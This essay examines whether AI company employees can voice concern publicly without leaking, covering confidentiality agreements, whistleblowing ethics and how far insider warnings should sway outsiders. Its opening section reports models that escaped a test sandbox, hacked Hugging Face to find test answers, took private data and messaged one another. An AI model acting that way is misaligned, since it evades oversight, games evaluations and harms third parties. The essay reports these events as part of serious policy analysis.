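# Public dissent by AI company staff as an alternative to leaking

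## Who AI company staff are, what they know and what they have promised to keep secret

Public dissent by AI company staff is open disagreement by current or departing employees with the direction of their company or the whole industry, without disclosing nonpublic information. Nonpublic information is anything they learned through the job that the company has not released. Examples of dissent include an engineer signing a joint statement that asks for slower development, a researcher resigning and explaining why on social media, and a researcher joining a protest march past the office. A leak occurs when a person gives nonpublic information to the press or the public without permission, usually anonymously.

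The difference between public dissent and leaking matters more in AI than in most industries. This is because AI company employees know things about a fast-moving and possibly dangerous technology that outsiders learn late or never, and their contracts usually require them to keep quiet about it.

### The companies and their staff

A handful of companies build the most powerful AI systems, according to *Leading AI companies*, a collection of databases from the research group Epoch AI. They are called frontier AI companies. Epoch AI counted five leading companies by computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; the AI laboratory of Meta, Facebook's parent company; and SpaceXAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company.

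AI companies have grown quickly. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, a figure from its stock-market listing filing that appears in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, which relayed a Financial Times report based on two unnamed people. Google DeepMind still had far more staff than either in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*.

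Many of these people never work with a model in development. Epoch AI found that sales and related work was the top hiring category in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's job postings, though postings show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs. The number who train, test and study frontier models is therefore a guess, but it is probably more than a few thousand across the five companies and well below their combined headcount. Fewer still work on making AI safe. Mathieu Lariviere, who works at Meta, put that group at fewer than 10,000 people worldwide (quoted in Deseret News, 2026).

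### What staff see before anyone else

Technical employees use new models before release, as well as some that the company will never release. They read test results that may not appear in a published report, hear when something has gone wrong, and know roughly what the company intends to build next and when. This puts them ahead of the public, and the gap became unusually clear in the summer of 2026, because OpenAI later published a dated account of an incident that set off much of that year's dissent.

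In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had lowered their safeguards for the test and confined them to an environment without direct internet access. The models escaped, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for the answers to the test, and took a limited amount of private data. No human had directed them to do this. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in, and announced it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a combination of its own models, one of them unreleased, was responsible.

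OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a fuller account and called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. The model chiefly responsible was a research model built only for internal use, so nobody outside OpenAI could have examined it beforehand. The first signs, which the public had not known about, came in late May, about eight weeks before the incident was first disclosed. An internal team had seen one of the company's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) reaching the internet when it was not supposed to.

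What the team saw in May was an early symptom, six weeks before the break-in, and word of it did not spread far. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realize that the agents had also been passing messages to one another, or understand what that meant. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that "OpenAI's staff knew", since knowledge inside a company is divided and an employee who has one part of it may have no idea of the rest.

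Even so, insiders knew much more than outsiders. Three days after the disclosure, OpenAI faced growing calls to publish more about what had happened (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The full technical report came a month later. Until then, employees on the investigation could read the records, while most other people depended on a blog post and its updates. OpenAI also gave two outside organisations that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, access to internal records (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*), and they published their own findings on the same day in August.

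### What they have promised

Four legal ideas govern what such an employee can say, and people often run them together.

A *confidentiality agreement*, or nondisclosure agreement (NDA), forbids staff to disclose nonpublic information. An employee who has watched an unreleased model cheat on a safety test would break the agreement by saying "Our next model cheated on its safety test in May." The employee could still say "I think the industry is moving too fast," even if the test is what changed their mind, because the listener would learn nothing about the test.

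A *non-disparagement agreement* forbids criticism of the company, even when every fact behind the criticism is public. A former employee who has signed one may not say, for example, that the company's published safety report is thin and that it should have held the model back. The exit contracts that OpenAI gave departing staff until 2024 made such terms notorious in the industry.

*Trade secrets* are protected by law as well as by contract. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The recipe for training a model is an obvious example. Someone who revealed the mix of training data that improved a model could be sued even if they had never signed a confidentiality agreement. The news that half a team objected to a product launch is unlikely to count as a trade secret, though a broadly worded confidentiality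 agreement might well cover it.

*At-will employment* is the normal arrangement for private-sector workers in the United States. Either side may end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not rule out, or for no reason. This does not make any statement unlawful, but unless an exception in state or federal law applies, an at-will employee who declares "my company should stop training larger models" can be fired for it despite having broken no promise.

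Staff have complained about these terms for some time. In 2024 a group of them wrote in an open letter, reported by The Hill, that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked companies to drop any ban on criticism about risk. They also thought the law on whistleblowing, the disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, was too narrow to help, because the law focuses on illegal acts and many of the dangers they had in mind were not yet regulated.

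The first complaint goes too far if taken literally, because employees who sign a confidentiality agreement can still say publicly that they are worried. But the agreement prevents them from sharing their evidence, and a worry without evidence is easy to dismiss. Employees who can't tell which of their reasons are secret may also decide it is safer to say nothing.

### What most of the dissent is about

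Employees have objected to many things their companies do, but most of the dissent in 2026 is about the prospect that AI will take over AI research.

AI companies improve their models by having people form ideas, write code, run experiments and study the results. Models already do part of that work. If they come to do nearly all of it, each generation of models will speed up the making of the next, and progress that once took years might take months. Finding out whether a model is safe may not speed up to match, particularly if it still depends on people understanding what they see. The companies would then own systems whose abilities exceeded anyone's means of checking or restraining them. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement of this concern, "Pacing the Frontier", in July, according to Fortune (2026). "Pacing the Frontier" describes a real risk that "capability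 development rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control ..." (quoted in The Indian Express).

The automation of routine work at AI companies is well under way, but the runaway acceleration of AI progress is still a forecast, and the signatories wrote that its size is hard to predict. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports, from the prospectus, that Anthropic's models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had been doubling roughly every month. These figures measure code and spending. A company can write far more code without having proportionally more ideas, and the figures don't show how much faster the models are improving.

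Anthropic has openly told prospective investors that using AI to accelerate its own research may make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safeguards. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes the passage from the company's filing. An employee who wants to raise the subject in public can cite that filing.

The other half of the worry is competition. Even if every company would prefer a slower pace, provided the others slowed down too, each has reason to keep going. A company that stops alone loses customers, investors and staff to the rest, and the technology arrives at about the same time anyway. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI argued in a comment beside his signature, which The Indian Express also printed, that by default companies and countries each gain from going as fast as possible, even if humanity would do better with a slower arrival. His colleague Micah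 Carroll feared an international race in which "no nation will win, and we will all lose together", Deseret News reported.

Company documents support some of this. After a close reading of Anthropic's filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company did not intend to slow frontier AI development on its own and expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its research. This is one reader's interpretation of a document meant to attract investors, and it describes the situation in October 2026. But other pressures also discouraged slowing down. According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Chinese developers had competitive models, and executives feared that an agreement among rivals to pause might breach antitrust law.

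### From the group chat to the street

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, according to nine people cited in an article in The Irish Times. Many agreed that the industry was building AI too fast. Later that year Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and named the hack as one reason he had become more alarmed. Staff at several companies, including Meta, then talked in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some pressed their executives for a pause.

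The reporters spoke to about a dozen employees out of many thousands, which is enough to establish that people at more than one company shared the worry, but far too few to show how common it was. After the resignation, one Anthropic employee messaged colleagues, "Jacob took the group chat public." They had already been saying to each other what Coxon said publicly.

Confidentiality never prevented staff from giving this sort of opinion, so contracts do not fully explain why it had stayed in the chat. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the same reporters that people had been very scared of seeming too alarmist or too extreme.

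*You Should Come to The AI Protest* had made that argument before the incident became public. The essay, written in the run-up to a march in San Francisco on 11 July 2026, is addressed in part to people who work at the companies on the route. It argues that employees, unlike the nurses and artists who can also march, can say that they understand these systems, are building them and still want everyone to slow down, and that by turning up they use their position "without having to actually leak anything".

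Public dissent appeals to employees who are worried about a danger but bound by a confidentiality agreement. It depends, however, on the public and lawmakers believing an insider's warning even though the insider has to leave out the details. What can a worried employee do in public without revealing secrets, and how much of what a leak would achieve can that accomplish?

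## Where dissent ends and disclosure begins

Whether an employee's statement counts as public dissent or disclosure usually depends on whether it reveals nonpublic information, who receives it, and whose name is on it. Public dissenters reveal no nonpublic information, speak to the general public, and use their own names. They must also disagree with where the company or the industry is heading, so an engineer who praises a new model on a podcast isn't a dissenter, even if they reveal nothing confidential.

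### Five things that look like public dissent

| | Reveals nonpublic information? | To whom? | Under whose name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public dissent | No | The public | The employee's own |
| Leak | Yes | The press or the public | Usually nobody's |
| Whistleblowing to an authority | Yes | A regulator or other body able to act | The employee's own, or withheld |
| Objection inside the company | Not to outsiders | Managers and colleagues | Usually the employee's own |
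| Authorised company advocacy | Only what the company chooses to release | The public, lawmakers, customers | The company's |
| Civil disobedience | Not necessarily | The public | The protester's own, while openly breaking a law |

Scholars have no settled definition of a *leak*. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen 2013), a study of leaks from the US government, takes its definition from common usage: an insider gives confidential information to a member of the media, outside any formal process, and expects to stay anonymous. The information may be confidential by law, policy or convention. Pozen excludes signed speeches and memoirs because their source is known. That exclusion suits a study of anonymous sources, but it would be a mistake here. An employee who posts a secret test result under their own name has disclosed it as fully as one who secretly gives it to a reporter, so the post counts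 as disclosure rather than dissent.

*Whistleblowing* is harder to separate because some definitions of it also cover public dissent. The philosopher Sissela Bok wrote that whistleblowers "sound an alarm from within the very organization in which they work" (Bok (1980), in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*). A researcher who warns the public about AI while working at an AI company fits that description. Later writers usually define the term more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, a whistleblower is typically an insider who goes around the chain of command with nonpublic information about illegal or immoral activity in order to correct it. Its example is Tyler Shultz, who told a state regulator that his employer, the blood-testing company Theranos, was deceiving people about its products.

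*The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) reports that Bok later proposed a different dividing line, defining whistleblowing as dissent that includes an accusation. This works badly for AI. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives", which is an accusation but contains no hidden fact. Whether someone revealed nonpublic information is a better test and easier to apply.

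Most disagreement starts as objection inside the company. In *The Dissenting Voice*, an article for workplace safety professionals, Rebbitt (2013) describes whistleblowing as the final step of principled dissent within an organisation. Public dissent belongs somewhere before that step, but it is harder to support than internal dissent because a researcher who can point to confidential test results when arguing with a manager who has seen them has to leave them out in public.

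*Authorised advocacy* can use the same words as dissent. Isaac and Conger, in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, reported that days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that included the sentence "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of models". That sentence would be public dissent from the industry's course if an engineer wrote it in a personal capacity, but from the chief executive it is company policy, and the company can release whichever secrets help its case. Governments also release secrets selectively, but less openly. Pozen calls an authorised disclosure disguised as a leak a "plant", and a half-authorised one a "pleak". Sagar (2013), in *Creaky Leviathan*, a reply to Pozen, doubts that plants fool attentive observers for long, since they can ask whose interests a disclosure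 serves. The same question is worth asking when an employee's personal opinion matches the company's lobbying position.

*Protest and Dissent* uses the philosopher John Rawls's standard account, which defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, meant to change a law or policy, for which the person accepts legal responsibility. Signing a statement or walking in a permitted march is legal, but an employee who sits in the office doorway and waits for the police is breaking the law, and may be dissenting without revealing anything. Philosophers call this indirect disobedience because the protester does not object to the trespass law itself. Most of them accept it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, since people cannot directly disobey every unjust policy. AI protesters have little choice but to disobey indirectly,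 because no law orders anyone to build a frontier model.

### Why disclosure needs more justification

Philosophers who write about whistleblowing mostly assume that it is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. Many ground this in a duty of loyalty to the employer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others answer that a job is an exchange of money for labour and creates no such duty. This dispute matters less for AI staff because they have usually also promised confidentiality in writing. Public dissent does not break that promise. Anyone who still condemns it must hold a demanding view of loyalty, one that obliges employees to hide their opinions on a matter of public safety.

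Rahul Sagar, a political theorist who works on state secrecy, sets a demanding standard for disclosure, which Noden (2016) summarises in *Politics*. The disclosure must concern an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, and pose no disproportionate threat to public safety. The person disclosing must use the least drastic means of drawing attention to the abuse, and give their name so that the public can examine their motives.

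Some of this applies poorly to a private company, which has no public authority to abuse in the ordinary sense, but the requirement to use the least drastic means still applies well. If a signed opinion would get regulators to look into a danger, an employee who publishes internal documents instead has done more damage than the purpose required. Delmas starts from a more sympathetic position and reaches a similar conclusion. She holds that people who expose government secrets should try lawful routes first, unless they have reason to think those routes useless. She also wants them to minimise harm, and to expose only serious wrongdoing or policies that the public ought to know about and debate.

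Whether dissent can ever be enough depends on why one thinks people should blow the whistle. For Richard De George, an employee may do so to prevent harm to society, and whether they must depends partly on the chance of success and the risk to the employee. On this view, voicing an opinion is as good as leaking a document if it prevents the harm. Michael Davis bases the duty on complicity. He argues that employees must speak when they believe that the company is doing serious wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they publicly reveal what they know. On his account, a safety researcher who believes this but only signs an open letter and returns to work on the next model is still complicit, because they have not revealed what they know. Resigning would end their contribution. Davis's theory covers only current insiders, which many find odd because it excludes people usually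 called whistleblowers, such as Jeffrey Wigand, a former employee of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson.

Forrester (2013) objects to Sagar's wish to inspect whistleblowers' motives. In her review of his book, *When states keep secrets, who decides which ones are worth keeping?*, she calls the focus on intentions a red herring and argues that what whistleblowers uncover is what matters. She is largely right about documents, because a genuine memo stays genuine whoever copied it. But a public dissenter brings no document, so the audience has only the person's name, their job and whatever it can work out about their motives. The definition of public dissent should therefore include speaking under one's own name.

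### The "Right to Warn" letter

The 2024 open letter that complained of broad confidentiality agreements also called on companies to adopt four principles, which cover both dissent and disclosure.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Seven gave their names and six signed anonymously, including all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the text. It revealed nothing confidential, so it was not a leak. But the anonymous signatures are public dissent only in a weak sense, because readers could not question those six people or check who they were.

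In shortened form, the signatories asked each company to commit to the following:

1. It will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by withholding a vested economic benefit, such as shares the person has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for staff to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
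3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff may raise such concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the former OpenAI employees who signed the open letter, matches each principle to a type of information. The ban on anti-criticism agreements concerns public facts and personal opinions, which are what public dissent uses. The anonymous channel carries confidential information to people who can act on it, so it belongs to whistleblowing. The principle against retaliation covers all confidential information related to a concern, once other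 routes have failed. Saunders imagines an employee, Eve, who reports a danger through the anonymous process, gets no answer by a 30-day deadline, and then talks to a reporter, sharing as little as possible. He thinks a good company would leave her alone, even though she has disclosed nonpublic information to the press.

Saunders takes the principle of open criticism to cover confidential information as well as dissent, though he excludes trade secrets and intellectual property. He reads it this way because a company can define "confidential information" as any nonpublic information about itself, including internal discussions and details of safety systems that give it no competitive advantage. Suppose an employee hears colleagues say openly that they don't care whether the company's AI makes fair decisions. Under such a definition, the employee could not repeat this outside the company, even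 though it would not help a competitor understand the technology.

Under a definition that broad, employees can hardly describe their working day without disclosing something. The signatories proposed narrowing what companies may keep secret. If companies accepted this, much of what now counts as disclosure would become ordinary speech. This would help staff who want to give reasons for their worry, but companies would lose some of the privacy they legitimately want for their deliberations.

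The closing words of the fourth principle go further than the summary suggests. The signatories accepted that staff should start with an anonymous process once an adequate one exists, but wrote that until then staff should remain free to take concerns to the public. A company without such a process could therefore not object that an employee had gone public first.

According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, OpenAI replied by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a safety committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders. Both are internal, but the signatories had also asked for recipients outside the company. Who counts as a proper outside recipient is still contested. In 2026, for example, OpenAI and three researchers it had dismissed disagreed over the researchers' communications with the outside evaluator METR.

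Whoever decides what is secret can later change that decision. Delmas recounts the case of Thomas Drake of the National Security Agency, who complained through official channels about domestic surveillance and eventually gave unclassified documents to a newspaper. The agency then classified them. Prosecutors charged Drake under the Espionage Act, dropped those charges just before trial, and accepted a guilty plea to a misdemeanour. AI companies have no such criminal powers, but an employee with a vague confidentiality clause faces a milder version of the same problem, because the company may not say what the clause covers until after the employee has spoken.

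### Disclosure without stating a secret

Dissent is hard to separate from disclosure when an insider gives away a secret without stating it. Every honest opinion from an insider gives a faint clue to what they have seen, and if that counted as disclosure, nobody at an AI company could express an opinion about AI in public. A more workable test is whether a well-informed outsider could identify a particular nonpublic fact from the insider's remark and be confident that it is true.

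Suppose an employee who has seen an unreleased model says, "I am more worried than I was a year ago." To use invented figures, suppose outsiders had put the chance that the model did badly on its safety tests at 30%. If 60% of employees who had seen bad results would make this remark, and 40% of those who had seen good ones would too because the public news is worrying enough, an outsider who hears it should raise the estimate to about 39%. Nobody could print a change that small as news, so the remark is public dissent rather than disclosure.

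A public statement of worry becomes disclosure if the speaker adds "since I started testing our next model", because the worry then has only one likely source. A narrow enough subject can have the same effect. "I am more worried about biological weapons" may hint at test results if the speaker is the one person who runs the company's biological tests and says it in the week those tests finish.

Confirming a press story is disclosure, even when millions of people have already read it. The company has still not released the leaked fact, and a named insider who says "yes, that's accurate" makes the report almost certain. Governments also distinguish between leaking and confirming. On the covert US drone programme, Sagar quotes Pozen's point that unnamed officials could shape opinion without the risks "that official acknowledgement may entail". A denial is also disclosure, since it reveals what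 is not happening inside the company. An employee who denies false stories but declines to comment on true ones soon reveals which are true. The safe course is to decline to comment on every story in the same way. The employee can still give an opinion. "If that report is right, the company should stop" is dissent, as long as the speaker would say it whether or not the report was right.

An employee who says "Most of my colleagues think we should pause" is disclosing a fact about other people, learned at work and unknown outside, even though it sounds like an opinion. The statement falls within the "internal discussions" on Saunders's list. The disclosure is probably mild, since it reveals no trade secret and may do the company no harm beyond embarrassment. Employees can avoid the problem by speaking only for themselves or by citing colleagues who have already gone public. The 1,200 signatures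 on "Pacing the Frontier", for example, gave AI staff a number they could quote without breaking a confidence.

A resignation just before a launch is more awkward, because the timing conveys a message even if the person doesn't explain it. Lawyers have faced this problem for decades. A lawyer who discovers that a client is committing fraud may not be allowed to reveal it, but can sometimes make a "noisy withdrawal" by leaving the client and disavowing earlier work. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Noisy Withdrawals* traces the idea to a formal opinion of the American Bar Association. Such a withdrawal hints at the fraud, and New York's former code for lawyers treated it as a disclosure that needed permission. The code allowed lawyers to reveal secrets "to the extent implicit in withdrawing" an opinion, as the New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *'Noisy Withdrawal' from Client's Fraud* explains.

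The legal profession treats a quieter exit more leniently. Lawyers who ask a court for permission to drop a client can simply cite "professional considerations". The State Bar of Wisconsin (2026) describes this phrase as a tried way of asking the judge to infer what is left unsaid. The bar association has ruled that withdrawing creates no implicit exception to confidentiality, according to the ABA Journal's *In withdrawal filings, client confidentiality must be guarded*. Lawyers who hint at a problem this way are therefore still forbidden to disclose the facts behind it.

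The same division applies to AI staff. A safety researcher who resigns the week before an announced launch and writes that the industry is moving too fast has dissented. Observers will suspect that something is wrong with the product, but they can't tell what, and the researcher may have left over pay or a quarrel. If the researcher instead withdraws their name from that product's safety report, that is disclosure, because it implies that a specific document is unsound. Any mention of a launch that the company has not yet announced is also disclosure.

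Several harmless remarks can together reveal a secret. Suppose an engineer says on a podcast that safety testing at their company always ends six weeks before a release, then a month later posts a photograph of the party that marked the end of testing. Anyone who combines the two can work out the release date. Intelligence agencies call this the mosaic theory. Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, which introduces a 2005 article by Pozen, explains that items of little use alone can become valuable in combination. Jaffer (2010) observes in *The Mosaic Theory* that this is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but people usually offer it as an argument. The problem with the argument is that almost anything could be a piece of some mosaic. WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* reported that Pozen argued the theory is by its nature especially prone to abuse.

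Whether a statement counts as disclosure should depend on what the speaker could have foreseen. The engineer supplied both pieces of information and could have noticed that together they revealed the date, so this is disclosure, though perhaps careless. If two engineers who had never spoken to each other had each supplied one piece, neither would have disclosed the date. If every piece was already public, an outsider could have worked out the date too. An insider can therefore safely combine public facts unless the choice of facts itself reveals something, for example by drawing attention to one obscure job advertisement among thousands.

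After Coxon resigned, Isaac and Conger quoted a group chat among Anthropic workers that The New York Times had viewed. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote. The quoted messages contain only opinions and nothing about a model or a test. Whoever showed them to the newspaper was still leaking, because they gave a reporter an internal conversation that outsiders could not see, and the published account doesn't name the source. Isaac and Conger do not say whether the chat ran on the company's systems or on private phones. That might matter to a court, but it matters less to whether this was a leak, because colleagues in a closed group chat expect privacy by convention, even if no contract requires it.

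The people who wrote the messages were talking to colleagues, so they neither leaked nor publicly dissented. Any of them could have publicly dissented that evening by posting "I agree with Jacob" under their own name. Posting "It's what we've all been saying" would not have qualified, because it speaks for everyone else in the chat.

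## What outsiders can learn from an opinion, and what only a disclosed fact can show

The case for dissenting instead of leaking assumes that an insider's opinion can do most of the work that an insider's secrets would do. *You Should Come to The AI Protest* relies on it in calling an employee's presence on the march a "credible signal". Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders lack insiders' judgement more than they lack hidden facts.
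2. When an insider states a judgement, a reasonable listener changes their mind.
3. An insider can state it without breaking a promise.
4. A leak does damage that dissent avoids.

If these were true of every worry, no employee would ever need to leak. They are true of some worries and false of others.

### What outsiders are missing

By the autumn of 2026 the public had plenty of facts about frontier AI. OpenAI had published its account of the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic had told investors that its models' capabilities might outrun its safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had told reporters that monitoring the thoughts of AI models would keep getting harder, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Most readers can't judge whether a model's escape from a test environment is an ordinary bug or a sign that nobody can control these systems. Someone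 who trains models can offer an informed view without disclosing any new facts. When a US congressman backed "Pacing the Frontier" in August, he cited both the warnings of AI staff and escapes that the companies had already disclosed (Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

An employee's opinion is much less helpful when outsiders want to know what a company did. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The public knows this because somebody let New York Times reporters see the messages, which they described in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*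 (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). An employee who had posted "I think OpenAI is careless about security" would have been right, but the public would not have learned from the post that top managers had received a specific warning and set it aside.

Lobbying is similar. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin discusses a draft federal law that Anthropic had been quietly circulating. Under the leaked text, the government could halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved the case and took it to one particular court, and the order would lapse after 45 days. Readers could judge those terms for themselves, which they couldn't have done if an Anthropic employee had only expressed unease about the company's lobbying.

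Jason Wolfe of OpenAI signed "Pacing the Frontier" and commented that democratic decisions about AI are impossible if the public and policymakers don't have the information they need. His comment is preserved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatures and comments as they stood on 28 July. Later in the year, more than two dozen people told Axios about doubts inside OpenAI and Anthropic over whether the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Inc. Russia, which summarised the Axios story, noted that outsiders could not assess the danger independently while the details of those models stayed secret.

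Outsiders need informed judgement more than new facts when they ask a broad question, such as whether the whole industry is moving too fast. To find out what one company did, knew or hid, they mainly need facts.

### How far one opinion should move a listener

A public statement of worry is often what economists call cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making it, it commits them to nothing, and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative, depending on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's. If both want the same outcome, the speaker can report exactly what they know and the listener can believe it. The more their interests differ, the vaguer a message has to be for the listener to believe it.

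In the standard version of their model, the danger is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and the speaker always wants the listener to act as if it were somewhat higher than it is. If the speaker's preferred exaggeration is 0.05, the listener can learn at most which of three bands the danger falls in. If it is 0.25 or more, the listener learns nothing. An engineer who wants slightly more caution than a legislator does can therefore convey whether the danger is low, medium or high, while a publicist who always gains from making the product sound powerful can't convey anything about the danger.

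An example with invented figures shows how much the motive matters. A legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that AI development is dangerously fast, and then one of three things happens.

| What the legislator learns | Chance of this if development is dangerously fast | Chance of this if it isn't | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer with no product to promote gives a warning | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
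| An engineer who might say it anyway, to promote the product, gives the same warning | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 23% |
| A leaked test report shows serious failures | 80% | 4% | 20 | 83% |

We can check the 43% by imagining 100 cases that look identical to the legislator. Development is dangerously fast in 20 of them, and the engineer warns in 12 of those. The engineer also warns in 16 of the 80 safe cases, so 12 of the 28 warnings, or 43%, come from dangerous cases. The second engineer warns in 12 dangerous cases and 40 safe ones, so only 12 of those 52 warnings, or 23%, come from dangerous cases. The two engineers may use identical words, but the second engineer's warning is weaker evidence because that engineer warns more often when nothing is wrong.

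The leaked report is much stronger evidence because a safe industry would rarely produce one like it. But the ratio of 20 holds only if the report is genuine, complete and relevant, which can be less clear with a real leak. In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that might make its reasoning harder to follow, and OpenAI disputed the report. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* pointed out that he did not deny that OpenAI had used the technique. If a dispute like that cut the ratio from 20 to 5, the legislator's estimate would be 56%, not much higher than after the first engineer's opinion.

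### Paying to be believed

Speakers can make themselves more believable by making a sacrifice in order to speak. This is called a costly signal, an idea the economist Michael Spence introduced in 1973 with the example of job applicants. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but if a degree is easier for able people to earn, it distinguishes them even if they learned nothing useful. The sacrifice has to deter people who would be faking without deterring the others.

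Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reprints his statement that he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause even though it was clear to him that he would lose his vested equity. His willingness to give up that equity is strong evidence that he wasn't trying to advertise a chatbot.

However, a large sacrifice only shows that the speaker is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. In the example, the ratio might be 3 instead of 1.2 if the engineer gave up a fortune to speak. No sacrifice would raise it to 20, because the listener still has only one person's interpretation of evidence that nobody else can inspect.

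*You Should Come to The AI Protest* calls an employee's attendance a credible signal, but it also assures employees that marching is unlikely to be held against them when they look for work. These claims are in tension, because the less an employee risks by marching, the less it shows about their sincerity. Attendance still carries some weight, because the marcher has expertise and because walking past one's own office with a sign is awkward. Signing a statement can involve even less risk. Dario Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", so an Anthropic engineer who signed it was agreeing with the chief executive, and 267 of the 1,134 people on the list in late July were anonymous.

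### Ten colleagues, one piece of evidence

Suppose ten engineers each give the legislator the warning with a likelihood ratio of 3. If their reasons were independent, the ratios would multiply to 59,049, and the legislator's estimate should rise from 20% to more than 99.9%.

That would be a serious mistake if the ten work on the same team and all base their warning on the same test. In the simplest case, all ten give a warning if the test goes badly and none do if it goes well. The other nine then add nothing to the first engineer's warning, and the legislator's estimate stays at 43%. Two engineers at different companies, each with separate evidence, would raise it to 69%. Real colleagues differ more than this, so extra warnings help show that the first engineer wasn't an eccentric who misread the results. But a listener can't learn more from ten people who all rely on one test than from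 the test itself.

In the comments on "Pacing the Frontier", for example, Alex Cloud and Nicholas Joseph, both of Anthropic, each describe the company's models taking over more of its research work. They have different jobs but describe the same change at the same company, so a legislator has closer to one piece of evidence than two. Dawn Song of Meta cites tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. A reader who has seen Joseph's comment therefore learns more from Song's than from Cloud's.

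How much outsiders can learn from public dissent also depends on how many people could have spoken. A company with thousands of employees will contain ten very worried ones whether or not there is anything to worry about, so it means little that ten came forward. It is more informative when a large share of the staff does. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, treated the 1,224 signatures on the statement as evidence in themselves because they showed that such a text could win that much support.

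The signers supported a particular text, though. "Pacing the Frontier" is about being able to slow down, and Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed it while writing that he did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. A legislator who took his signature as agreement that development is dangerously fast would be misreading him.

### Is the alarm too vague, or just hype?

The main complaint about the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter was that its signatories named no specific danger. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained of "opaque open letters" whose signatories did not connect their fears to their own companies' products and decisions. The newsletter found a single specific charge in the accompanying New York Times story, where some employees said they believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing. Microsoft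 denied it at the time. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, had expected a list of dangers and found a text about nondisclosure agreements. In *The Open Letter*, Hammond urged the signatories to say what they knew, whatever the consequences, arguing that they were smart people who would always find other work.

This criticism is a little unfair, because the letter was meant to obtain permission to speak. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed it while saying he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. Platformer also gave the obvious explanation that the charges were thin because the signatories' contracts forbade them to say more.

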